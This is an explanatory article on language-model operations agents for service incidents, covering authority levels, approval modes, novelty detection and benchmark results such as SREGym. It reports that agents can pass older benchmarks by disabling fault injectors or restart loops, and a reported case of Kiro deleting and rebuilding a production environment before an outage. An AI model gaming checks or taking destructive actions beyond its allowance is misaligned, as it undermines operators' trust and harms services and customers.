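# How AI operations agents handle unfamiliar incidents, and when they should call a human

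## What an operations agent does during an incident

An **operations agent** is a language-model system that helps keep a computer service running. When an online shop slows down or a bank's payment system stops responding, the agent queries the service's records, looks for the cause and, where its owners allow it, changes the running service to fix the problem. People still do most of this work. An **on-call engineer** responds to alarms during a shift, day or night, and calls colleagues when the problem is in a system they know better. Cloud companies now sell agents meant to start working on the problem before the engineer does.

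Failures that nobody has documented are the hard cases, and the agent also needs a way to tell when to give up on them and call a human. These cases are easier to understand after seeing an ordinary one.

### One incident, from alarm to recovery

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a failure that could happen at any online shop. A team releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache, a store of data held ready for reuse. Nobody has limited the cache's size, so memory fills up. The program has to pause more and more often to reclaim memory, and payment calls wait during each pause. When the checkout service gets no answer in time, it sends the same call again, and these retries slow the payment service further. Eventually the delay crosses the **service-level objective**, the target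 for speed or availability that the team has committed to, and an alarm fires after some customers have already abandoned their orders.

The **fault** is the underlying condition that can produce wrong behaviour, in this case the unlimited cache in the new release. Slow calls, retries and the alarm are **symptoms**. The **incident** is the whole period in which the service misses its objective or is at credible risk of missing it. Fault and symptom often appear in different places. Retries and queues can make a service that is only affected by the fault look more abnormal than the one that contains it, so an engineer who starts with the loudest alarm may be looking in the wrong place.

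The engineer relies on **telemetry**, the data that a service emits about itself. It includes metrics (numbers over time, such as memory in use), logs (the lines that programs write as they work) and traces (the route of a single request from service to service). Telemetry has gaps because many services keep only a sample of their traces and some components write no useful logs. Clocks on different machines are also out of sync. The engineer may also have a **runbook**, written instructions for a known kind of incident. A runbook for high memory use might well recommend a restart.

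A restart would work for a while, because it empties the memory, speeds up the calls and stops the alarm, but the cache still has no limit and begins to fill again. Engineers therefore distinguish **mitigation**, which restores the service, from **diagnosis**, which identifies the fault. Going back to the previous release removes the fault, but the incident lasts until the delay is within its objective and the queues of waiting requests have drained. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the first link in the chain at which an operator could have stepped in. An incident may have several root causes. In this one, the same leak might have caused only a mild slowdown if the checkout service had retried less often.

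The survey divides incident handling into six stages. Detection establishes that something is wrong and when it began. Triage groups related alerts, such as those from payments and checkout, into one incident and assigns it an owner. Localisation ranks the likely locations of the cause, and diagnosis explains how the cause produced the failure. Mitigation restores the service. Learning uses the outcome to prepare for future incidents, for example by improving a runbook or adding a test that catches caches with no size limit before release. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A program can correctly name the payment service without identifying the release as the cause, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful repair. The stages therefore need separate measures, such as ranking accuracy for localisation, and recovery time and side effects for mitigation.

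### The agent's loop

Software known as AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) has helped with parts of this work for years. Most of these programs handle every incident the same way. They feed fixed inputs into a fixed model, which produces an anomaly score or a list of suspected causes for the engineer to interpret. An operations agent chooses its next step based on the last result. It forms one or more hypotheses about the cause, makes a **tool call** (a request to an outside program, such as a log search), reads the result and revises the hypotheses. It repeats this process until it stops, acts or hands the incident to a human.

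For the payment alarm, the agent might start with three possible explanations: a surge of customers, a slow database or a bad release. It looks up recent changes and finds that the payment service has a new version. It then checks memory use by version and finds it climbing only on machines running the new one, which counts against a surge. A few traces show that requests spend most of their time inside the payment service and hardly any in the database. Each query is worth running because its result could have favoured a different explanation. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, recommend the same approach for a very similar case, a service that slows down after a routine deployment. Their agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, runs a few queries that can distinguish between explanations, and proposes a mitigation.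 Any change must then pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, and must be reversible if the trial goes badly.

Zhao and colleagues put one turn of the loop into a formula. With words in place of most of their symbols, it reads:

$$\text{next step} \sim \pi(\text{beliefs},\ \text{observations},\ \text{service map},\ \text{knowledge},\ \text{tools},\ \text{permissions})$$

$\pi$ is how the agent chooses its next step, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. Its beliefs are its current view of the candidate causes, and its observations are everything it has seen so far. The service map records which services depend on which, and the knowledge includes runbooks and past incidents. A side condition limits actions to those the agent may take without a new human decision. New evidence changes the agent's beliefs but not its permissions, so being nearly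 certain of the leak does not give it permission to restart the payment service.

Reasoning cannot recover data that the telemetry never recorded. If the memory readings for the new version are missing, the agent can ask for another measurement or report that the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. Reporting this may be the right response even though it doesn't identify a cause.

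*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident on the servers behind Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's answers were stalling halfway. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the agent had put a diagnosis on the ticket, with its evidence and a recommended next action. The agent did the searching, which narrowed the cause to either a bug in production or the scaling of capacity, and the on-call engineer read the brief and decided which to pursue. This is one incident, reported by the team that runs both the servers and the agent.

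### Reads and write actions

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of that agent's tool calls are **reads**, which observe the service without changing its state. A call that does change the state is a **write action**. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, classifies each command as a read or a write (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running). Listing the web applications in an account is a read, so the agent does it immediately. Restarting one of them is a write and may need approval.

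Reads can be slow or expensive, and they can expose secrets, so Microsoft's agent refuses every command to the store where customers keep passwords and keys. But a mistaken read mostly wastes time, while a mistaken write can lengthen the outage. Even a sensible write alters the evidence. Restarting the payment service, for example, clears the full memory that would have shown what the cache was holding.

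An incident at AWS in mid-December 2025 illustrates the larger risk. Engineers let Kiro, working as a coding assistant rather than an operations agent, change a system without human intervention. Four people familiar with the matter, cited by Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, said Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of a service that lets customers explore their costs. A 13-hour interruption followed in parts of mainland China. AWS denies that the AI was at fault. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may be correct, and it shifts attention from how well a system reasons to what its owners let it do.

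### Levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues grade a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, regardless of the size of its model or the fluency of its explanations. A plain analytic program, which scores data that someone gives it, falls below the levels in the table. The last column shows the results of their audit of 22 language-model systems.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Systems in the audit |
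|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (copilot) | Retrieves, summarises, explains, recommends | Selects the evidence and carries out every step | 14 |
| Investigating with read access | Chooses and runs its own queries | Approves the conclusions and makes all changes | 6 |
| Acting with approval | Prepares or executes a specific, limited change | Authorises each change | 0 |
| Acting alone, within bounds | Investigates and executes reversible actions from an approved set | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | 2 |

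Using several models at once does not raise a system's level. Some of the 14 copilots are panels of agents that confer and vote, but someone else collects the evidence they discuss. Bilal and colleagues describe a similar ladder, in which each rung consists of the read tools, the write tools and the gates that no action may bypass. They also separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it, so a system on their ladder could draft the rollback of the payment release without being able to apply it.

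The audit records only tested behaviour, not everything a design might permit. Twelve of the 22 systems work on diagnosis and only four on mitigation. Two systems, Nissist and STRATUS, have write authority, and both are narrow in scope. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, executing the steps its tooling supports and passing the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tried it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS divides the work among several agents, most of them read-only, and can undo a repair that makes matters worse. It guarantees no lasting harm only under stated conditions, including that nothing else is changing the service at the same time and that the undo step faithfully restores the earlier state. It was tested on interactive benchmarks. Neither system has reached the top grade on the survey's scale of evidence, which requires a controlled comparison of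 outcomes in production. In the wider literature, the only system to reach it is Narya, which is older and doesn't use a language model. Narya predicts problems in virtual machines and picks from a small set of preventive actions.

These figures cover what researchers have tested, which is less than what companies have deployed. Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026, required an evaluation or a design framework, and excluded claims based only on marketing. Even so, it is awkward that the row for acting with approval is empty, because that is where the large cloud companies tell their customers to begin.

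### Two agents on sale

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two separate controls. Permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and by default it can only read them. Run modes, described in Microsoft's *Run Modes*, determine whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and recommends watching the agent for two to four weeks before a team switches any routine fix to Autonomous mode. A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles a given kind of alarm, starts in Autonomous mode. If a team grants write permission and keeps the plan's default, the agent will respond to those alarms without asking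 for approval.

The documentation also describes a sample incident. At 3:47 a.m. an alarm reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94% and rising, sees no recent deployment, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident in which a restart helped. It proposes a restart, the engineer approves, and memory falls to 42%. The agent then marks the incident as resolved. Microsoft presents this as a completed response, but by the standard of the payment case, the agent mitigated the problem without diagnosing it. Memory that climbs for hours, and has done so before, suggests a leak, which a restart would not fix.

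AWS announced the general release of its DevOps Agent in March 2026, calling it an "always-available operations teammate" that resolves and prevents incidents (AWS, 2026). At that time, the agent could investigate an incident and write a mitigation plan but could not carry it out. It gained write permissions on 25 August, according to Takayama (2026), who tested them in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An operator must approve each change separately, and the agent refuses deletions even when the operator has approved them.

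Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In the first trial, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan, but it could not make the repair because the repair was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. Two staged faults are weak evidence about reliability, but the first trial shows that an agent can have a workable plan for a repair and still have to hand the incident back to a human because it lacks the authority to act.

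In December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS released a successor, AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports AWS's claim that the agent also reviews changes before they reach production. At the same event, the start-up NeuBird introduced a product that Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, describes as making the agent the incident commander and bringing in humans when the situation needs their judgment. Engineers disagree about whether an agent should have that role, and much of the dispute concerns incidents that look nothing like the ones in the runbook.

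## What counts as an unfamiliar incident

Whether an incident is unfamiliar depends on what it is compared with. An incident that matches no runbook may still resemble one of the many software failures described in the public writing that the agent's language model was trained on. An **out-of-distribution incident** is one unlike those in a stated **reference set**, the collection of incidents or faults it is compared with. The term "out-of-distribution" comes from machine learning, where the reference set is usually a model's training data. An operations agent has at least four such sets.

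### Four reference sets

The largest set is the model's training data, and outsiders know little about what it contains. It probably includes many incidents, because cloud companies publish reports on their outages. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 of these reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure, with causes ranging from configuration errors to cascading failures. A model may have trained on many of them, which would make them a poor test of how it handles new incidents. A team that buys an agent can't easily find out which reports its model trained on.

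A company can also train a model further on its own incidents. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) used a version of GPT-3 trained on 20,000 incidents from a large cloud provider. The company knows exactly which incidents the model was trained on, but no new ones are added after training ends, while the services keep changing.

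Another set is the runbooks and past cases that an agent can look up during an investigation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 similar cases from a store of 98,308 past incidents. A store like this can grow whenever an engineer writes up an incident, but parts of it also go out of date. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a runbook at a Microsoft email service that went some time without mentioning a new table of errors on the team's own dashboard.

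The last set is the fault types in a test suite. If developers have adjusted an agent until it passes the suite, a high score is evidence of how well the agent handles those fault types, but only weak evidence of how well it handles others.

The payment service's unlimited cache shows how the sets can differ. Suppose the company has never had such a leak. Its runbooks wouldn't cover the incident, and neither would the data used to train a model further on the company's incidents, but the underlying model has almost certainly trained on explanations of memory leaks. The opposite happened at the email service. Messages got stuck because a customer had entered an invalid value in an internal setting, and incidents of this kind occurred 11 times in 15 days. The engineers soon knew the problem well, but a general-purpose model had probably never trained on anything about that setting.

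### New symptoms and new causes

Let $x$ stand for what the agent observes, such as alarms, logs and metrics, and let $y$ stand for the fault. The reference set then gives a probability for each pair, which splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is how often such observations occur in the set, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how often each fault turned out to be the cause when they occurred. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

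In a **covariate shift**, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. An equivalent in operations would be a cache with no size limit in a newly written delivery service. The service's name and log lines are new, but memory use that climbs only on machines running the latest release still points to a leak.

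In a **concept shift**, $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays the same, so a familiar alarm has a different cause. Usage varies, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term to new classes that were absent from training, which for an agent would be faults that nobody has recorded. Chen and colleagues list two categories of email service incidents in which messages were stuck in the submission queue. One was caused by the invalid setting, and the other by a network problem that made the authentication service unreachable. If an agent's past cases included only the invalid setting, it would find a good match for the network incident and start with the wrong cause.

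Bayes' rule shows what happens if the agent relies on its records alone:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

A fault that isn't in the reference set has a prior probability of $p(y) = 0$, so its probability stays zero whatever the agent observes. All the probability goes to the recorded faults, even if none of them fits well. This is strictly true of a program that chooses from a fixed list of causes. A language model can propose a cause that isn't on the list, but only if it looks beyond the past case that seems to match.

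Covariate shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use, can also cause errors. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) tested four diagnostic programs on known types of failure in services where those failures had not appeared during training. For each type, it used 60% of the affected services for training and the rest for testing. Two of the programs performed significantly worse, apparently because they depended on alerts that had appeared in training. All four were conventional diagnostic models rather than language-model agents.

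Concept shift, in which a familiar alarm has a new cause, is more dangerous because the agent has no obvious reason to slow down. The agent can see a new service name, but here the alarm looks ordinary and the retrieved case supports the wrong diagnosis. If the agent has write permission, it may then apply the old repair. At the email service, it might correct a customer's settings while the authentication service remains unreachable.

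How ordinary an incident looks also depends on how much the agent has examined. In another incident at the email service, the alarm reported only that a mail server could not connect to a front-door server, the machine that relays mail to the outside world. The front-door server had run out of network ports. Its socket data showed 15,276 UDP sockets (endpoints for one kind of network traffic), and a single process held 14,923 of them. That count was unusual, but an agent that read only the alarm would have seen nothing unusual. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that in images, concept shift rarely occurs without some change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs. The same is probably true of incidents, since a different fault usually leaves a different trace somewhere. However, the agent may reach a conclusion before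 it finds that trace, or the telemetry may not have recorded it.

### Four hard cases

Two known faults can make an unfamiliar incident when they occur at the same time. For example, one service may lose its configuration file while another has the wrong port number. Each fault is common in the reference set, but the pair may never have occurred, so its joint probability is close to zero. Test suites cannot cover many such pairs, because 90 fault types give 4,005 of them. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents sometimes repaired only some of the faults in a combined incident.

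*An old fault can need a new repair.* For example, the symptoms $x$ and the fault may match last year's case, but the team may have since replaced the component that the runbook says to restart. Nothing has shifted if $y$ is the fault, but $p(y \mid x)$ has changed if $y$ is the correct repair. Because an incident can be in distribution for diagnosis and out of distribution for mitigation, a claim about familiarity should specify the task.

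A repeat incident is still unfamiliar if nobody diagnosed the original. Microsoft's sample incident ended with a restart and no diagnosis. If memory fills up again, the new incident will closely match the record of this one, but the fault will still be unknown because the record contains no diagnosis.

*An attack that looks like a breakdown.* Chen and colleagues describe two incidents in which many processes crashed. A full disk caused one. In the other, an attacker was exploiting PowerShell, Microsoft's command tool, and the engineers had no runbook for the attack. For an agent that had seen only the full-disk incident, this would be a concept shift. The model's training data might well have covered similar attacks, but that would help only if the agent considered an attack as a possible cause.

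### How many incidents are new

Published estimates differ because researchers measure different kinds of novelty. Chen and colleagues looked at a year of incidents at the email service and found that 163 of 653, or about 25%, had a new category of root cause. Of those that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. The 25% figure measures new values of $y$, and it depends on how finely engineers divide the categories. It may also depend on the start date, since a fault last seen just before the year began could look new.

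Zhang and colleagues compared descriptions of incidents, which is closer to measuring novelty in $x$. They called 10.7% of incidents entirely unique because even the most similar past case had a similarity score below 0.2. Another 18.8% had a past case that scored above 0.8. The remaining 70% or so fall between these thresholds, so a modest change in the cutoff could greatly change the share of incidents counted as new. We would expect a gap like the one between 10.7% and 25% if incidents with new causes often had familiar descriptions, but the two studies cover different services and cannot establish that.

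A third estimate comes from help-desk tickets. In *Incident Memory*, Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) extracted 39 common sequences of steps from past tickets and found that they covered 84.3% of 6,934 later ones. Roughly half of the rest were rare types, and the other half had several root causes. However, the steps include only nine kinds of action, such as reassigning a ticket, so an incident can match a common sequence and still have a fault that nobody has seen before.

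Ruppe (2022) argued in *The Repeat Incident Fallacy*, a talk for reliability engineers, that incidents never truly repeat in complex systems at scale. She is right that no two incidents match in every detail, because the load, the software versions and the people on call are never all the same twice. But an agent only needs an incident to be similar enough to a past one for the old diagnosis or repair to work again, and the figures from Microsoft suggest that this is common. A percentage for "novel incidents" therefore means little without a reference set of past incidents and a rule for deciding what matches.

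Incidents don't become easier for people to handle just because they have happened before. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) examines about 2,000 investigations at Salesforce, a business-software company. Repeated incidents were about as severe as new ones and took about as long to resolve. The paper attributes this largely to the lack of any system for reusing findings from earlier investigations.

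### Detecting novelty

The simplest signal of novelty is low similarity to past cases. A program turns each incident's description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and measures the distance to the nearest past case. But a familiar fault can look new when the wording or the service's name changes, and a new fault can look old when its symptoms match. The score may also include things other than resemblance. Chen and colleagues calculate

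$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}(a,b)} \times e^{-0.3\,|T(a) - T(b)|}$$

where $T$ is the date of the incident. If $T$ counts days, an identical incident from ten days earlier scores about 0.05. That is a sensible way to rank past cases when most repeats come quickly, which is how the researchers use it, but the same score would be a poor novelty alarm.

Some search methods also cannot report that nothing matches. Li and colleagues tested three ways of finding **playbooks**, repair instructions that an agent had written after earlier incidents. On 30 incidents with no relevant playbook, similarity search always returned the five most similar ones. A language model that read the playbooks and inspected the live system offered a playbook in 17% of cases, but took a median of about eight minutes. Short programs that checked the system for the conditions of known faults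 offered one in 30% of cases and took 11 seconds.

Another signal is evidence that no hypothesis explains. The agent estimates how likely its observations would be under each candidate cause, and if they are unlikely under all of them, the fault may be new. In the payment case, this would happen if traffic was normal, the database was fast and memory was flat. Runbooks already contain simple versions of this test. *StepFly* (Mao and Li, 2025) describes one that compares the most frequent error in the logs with a list of known errors. If the error isn't on the list, the engineer continues to other checks and may eventually find that the problem is outside the runbook's scope. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to choose the past incident with the same cause or else select "Unseen incident".

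This method fails when a hypothesis is vague enough to fit anything, as "network trouble" often is. It also gives false alarms, because healthy services produce odd log lines that nobody can explain. The agent's design can also hide the signal. The diagnostic system in *OpsMem* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs for up to three rounds and then returns its best-supported hypothesis, even if the support is insufficient. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the diagnosis was confirmed.

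Conflicting diagnoses are a third possible sign that an incident is unfamiliar. A team could check for them by giving the same evidence to several models, or to one model several times. However, diagnoses can also conflict in ordinary incidents when the evidence is thin. A more serious problem is that models that have trained on similar text and retrieved the same past case may all agree on the same wrong cause. Agreement is therefore least reassuring in a concept shift, although disagreement can still be a reason to call a human.

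### The effect of incident memory

If many incidents recur, an agent should benefit from keeping a record of them. Li and colleagues built an agent that does this for applications on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. After resolving an incident, the agent writes a playbook with placeholders instead of service names, and a **detector**, a short program that checks for the fault and points to the playbook. Detectors run without a language model, so watching for known faults takes little compute.

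To test whether this memory helps with later incidents, the researchers let the agent learn from 50 incidents and then froze its memory. They gave it 30 new incidents that repeated known fault types with different details, and 30 whose fault types were absent from the memory. An agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) but no memory handled the same incidents.

| Faults | Agent | Median time | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both |
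|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Without memory | 584 s | 70% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Repeated | With memory | 282 s | 66.7% | 73.3% | 60% |
| First-time | Without memory | Similar to the agent with memory | 63.3% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| First-time | With memory | Similar to the agent without memory | 60% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

On repeated faults, memory halved the time and cut the amount of text the model processed by more than half, but it did not raise the success rate. The two success rates, 63.3% and 60%, differ by one incident out of 30. On first-time faults, the detectors suggested playbooks in nine incidents, all irrelevant, and the agent rejected them after checking them against the live system. The extra work raised the median amount of text processed by 17.7% but did not make the agent noticeably slower or less accurate.

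The form of the memory made a large difference. In a separate run of 200 incidents, the agent with playbooks and detectors fully resolved 65.4%, and the agent without memory 62.7%. An agent that searched raw records of past incidents by similarity fully resolved 59.4%. When the model chose which raw records to read, the agent fully resolved only 31.8%. Li and colleagues found that this last agent tended to fix on the first past case that looked relevant, even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. Such an agent would be especially likely to misdiagnose a familiar alarm with a new cause.

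The researchers injected these faults into open-source applications. By the standards of Zhao and colleagues, that kind of test can compare agents but does not show how they will behave in real failures. The first-time faults came from SREGym, a test suite of faults in Kubernetes applications. They were new to the playbooks, but the underlying model may have known many of them from its training.

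That may help explain why Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested OpsMem on 120 real incidents from Huawei, which employs some of the researchers. With long-term memory, its diagnosis exactly matched the engineers' in 78.3% of cases, against 30.8% without it. The memory began with knowledge from interviews, questionnaires and internal documents, much of which a model could not have learned from public text. Playbooks for common Kubernetes faults may mostly save a model time in working out what it already knows, while Huawei's records supplied facts it lacked. The researchers excluded the 120 test incidents from the initial memory, but they did not separate faults the memory already described from those it did not. The 78.3% therefore covers both familiar and unfamiliar incidents, in unknown proportions.

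## How agents perform on faults that earlier tests did not contain

A test can show how an agent handles unfamiliar faults only if it scores them separately from familiar ones. The SREGym suite, from which Li and colleagues took their first-time faults, groups its problems by whether older suites contained the same kind of fault. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model. Three solved about 60% of the older kinds of problem from start to finish, but only 15% to 28% of the new kinds. The drop may be due to unfamiliarity, to chance, or to the new problems being harder.

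### How SREGym works

SREGym contains 90 problems. For each one, it starts an application on Kubernetes, such as a hotel-booking site or a railway ticketing system, and sends it simulated customer traffic. It then introduces one or more faults. Some are wrong settings or buggy code in the application, some are incorrect actions by the programs that manage the cluster, and a few are in the operating system or the disk. The agent can search metrics, logs and traces and can run any command in Kubernetes's command-line tool, so it can repair the system as well as examine it.

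The older live suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench, mostly put a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system. An agent can also pass some of their tests without solving the problem. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent can find and disable the programs that inject the faults, and that a loop that keeps restarting components passes 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems. SREGym hides its fault injectors and checks the state of the service instead of the alarm.

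The researchers ran every agent with and without **noise**, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves and are unrelated to the fault. For example, a program might crash and restart, or the network might drop a few requests. In the noisy runs, SREGym set off two disturbances at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

An agent makes two submissions. The first is a written diagnosis, which a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) marks against a description of the injected fault. The marker answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. If $s$ is the share of yes answers in each group, the diagnosis passes when

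$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(s_{\text{where}} + s_{\text{what}} + s_{\text{extent}}\right) \ge \tfrac{7}{9}$$

A diagnosis needs seven yes answers out of nine to pass, so one that locates the fault perfectly but gets its nature entirely wrong will fail. Sonnet 4.6, which marks the diagnoses, also runs inside two of the four combinations under test and might favour its own style of answer. But it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, which makes a large bias unlikely.

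The agent makes its second submission to tell SREGym that it has finished its repair. Programs then check whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. A run is an **end-to-end success** if the agent both diagnoses the fault correctly and mitigates it successfully. Each agent attempted every problem three times, with a 30-minute limit per run.

### Results on old and new faults

The researchers tested the multi-agent system STRATUS with two models, as well as two general coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Without noise, Claude Code had the highest end-to-end rate over all 90 problems, at 60.7%. STRATUS had the highest mitigation rate, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. Noise cut the diagnosis rate by about ten percentage points for the three stronger combinations of agent and model. The mitigation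 rate fell less, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, where it dropped to 61.1%.

The 90 problems fall into three groups. Of these, 34 come directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 are similar failures, which are new problems whose fault types appear in the older suites in a different application or component. The remaining 13 have faults, or combinations of faults, that neither older suite contained. The table gives end-to-end success rates for each group.

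| Agent and model | Noise | Older problems (34) | Similar failures (43) | New failures (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 45.1% | 44.2% | 10.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | No | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 27.5% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 52.0% | 56.6% | 48.7% |
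| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 51.0% | 50.4% | 17.9% |

The agents handled the similar failures well. Without noise, three of the four combinations did better on them than on the older problems, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 did only five points worse. These failures move a known type of fault to a different service, which is close to a covariate shift. Similarly, Li and colleagues' agent did nearly as well on first-time faults as on repeated ones.

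The older problems have been public since 2025, so the models may have trained on them. If agents had simply memorised the answers, we would expect them to do worse on this group, where the same kinds of fault turn up somewhere else, but mostly they did not.

### Is unfamiliarity the cause of the drop?

With 13 new problems and three runs at each, every agent had 39 runs per condition. Claude Code's 28.2% is 11 successes. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent runs is

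$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $n = 39$, two standard errors come to about 14 percentage points either way. But runs at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 13 independent results, and the margin would widen to about 25 points. Even then, the gap between older and new problems without noise would be more than two standard errors for Claude Code and more than three for Codex and for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

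Smaller differences are much less reliable. Claude Code solved 11 of the 39 runs on new problems without noise and 19 with it. Irrelevant disturbances should not make diagnosis easier, so scores on this group can probably shift by eight runs through luck alone. With noise, Claude Code's score barely drops, from 52.0% on the older problems to 48.7% on the new ones, but Codex and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still show a large drop in both conditions.

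Diagnosis and mitigation also did not always decline together. Without noise, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell from 74.5% on older problems to 38.5% on new ones, while its mitigation rate rose slightly, from 71.6% to 74.4%. Codex and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 got worse at both, and their mitigation rates each fell by about 25 points. Measuring only whether service was restored would therefore miss Claude Code's decline, which matters because a repair made without a correct diagnosis may not last.

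A larger limitation is that the 13 problems are new relative to AIOpsLab and ITBench but may not be new to the models. Researchers published studies of failing disk sectors in 2007 and 2010, and a well-known paper on metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has gone, appeared in 2021. The models have very probably trained on text about both, so by the standard of the previous section, these faults are quite familiar from the public literature.

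The new problems may also be harder. Some combine two faults, and a diagnosis has to name both to score well. Others involve hardware faults, which are visible only through their effects on software. Human engineers might do worse on these problems too, but the study has no human scores for comparison. A better test would compare old and new problems that take experienced engineers about the same time to solve. Another would let an agent practise on some examples of a new fault type and then measure how much it improved on the rest. If practice helped a great deal, unfamiliarity was probably a large part of the difficulty.

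More problems would narrow the margins of error, and SREGym can generate them from 3,623 combinations of fault type and application. But 3,475 of those combinations involve general Kubernetes faults and only nine involve hardware or operating system faults, so problems generated at random would mostly add to the groups that agents already handle well.

In most conditions, these agents did much worse on a small set of low-level and compound faults, but the results don't establish that agents fail on unfamiliar faults in general. One of those faults shows how an agent can miss a cause it should know about.

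### A failing disk

In this problem, a disk returns errors on some reads. Databases on the affected machine crash and log "input/output error". The application's other services then lose their data, and the failure spreads.

STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times without noise. None of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22 (two yes answers to nine questions), and all of them scored zero on the questions about what the fault was. In different attempts, the agents blamed dropped connections from a cache service that reads from the database, heavy traffic, or an application that handled the read error badly. Clark and colleagues note that no agent proposed looking at the disk, although engineers would normally respond to such an error by reading the operating system's messages and the disk's health report. A health report might not show a simulated fault, but the agents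 never named faulty hardware as a possibility.

The agents may have spent their time looking for a cause among services and settings because most faults in such systems lie there. This seems more likely than ignorance, since any of these models would probably mention a bad disk if asked directly what can cause an input/output error.

A second study supports the view that disk faults are hard to recognise even when they are not new. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on root cause analysis (RCA) using 375 recorded failures from three demonstration applications. The failures were of only five types: processor, memory, disk, network delay and packet loss. With metrics and a Python interpreter, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus named the right service in 85.4% of runs but recognised none of the disk faults, calling most of them processor faults. A full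 set of 24 diagnostic tools raised its success on disk faults to 29.8%.

Luo and colleagues think the model names a fault after its most prominent symptom, and a slow disk can make processor readings look odd. Their agents saw no logs, so they lacked the error message that SREGym's agents had. Still, disk faults made up a fifth of their test, so they were hardly unusual there. This makes it more plausible that SREGym's disk problem is difficult because of where the evidence is, and would stay difficult even if the fault were familiar.

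### Stopping at the first plausible anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that all the agents tended to treat an abnormality they found as the cause and stop looking for other causes. In one problem, the front page of an online shop was missing a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS and Claude Code did not inspect the front page in any of their runs. STRATUS blamed another service's low memory limit and raised it, which did not fix the shop. Claude Code focused on the software that collects traces.

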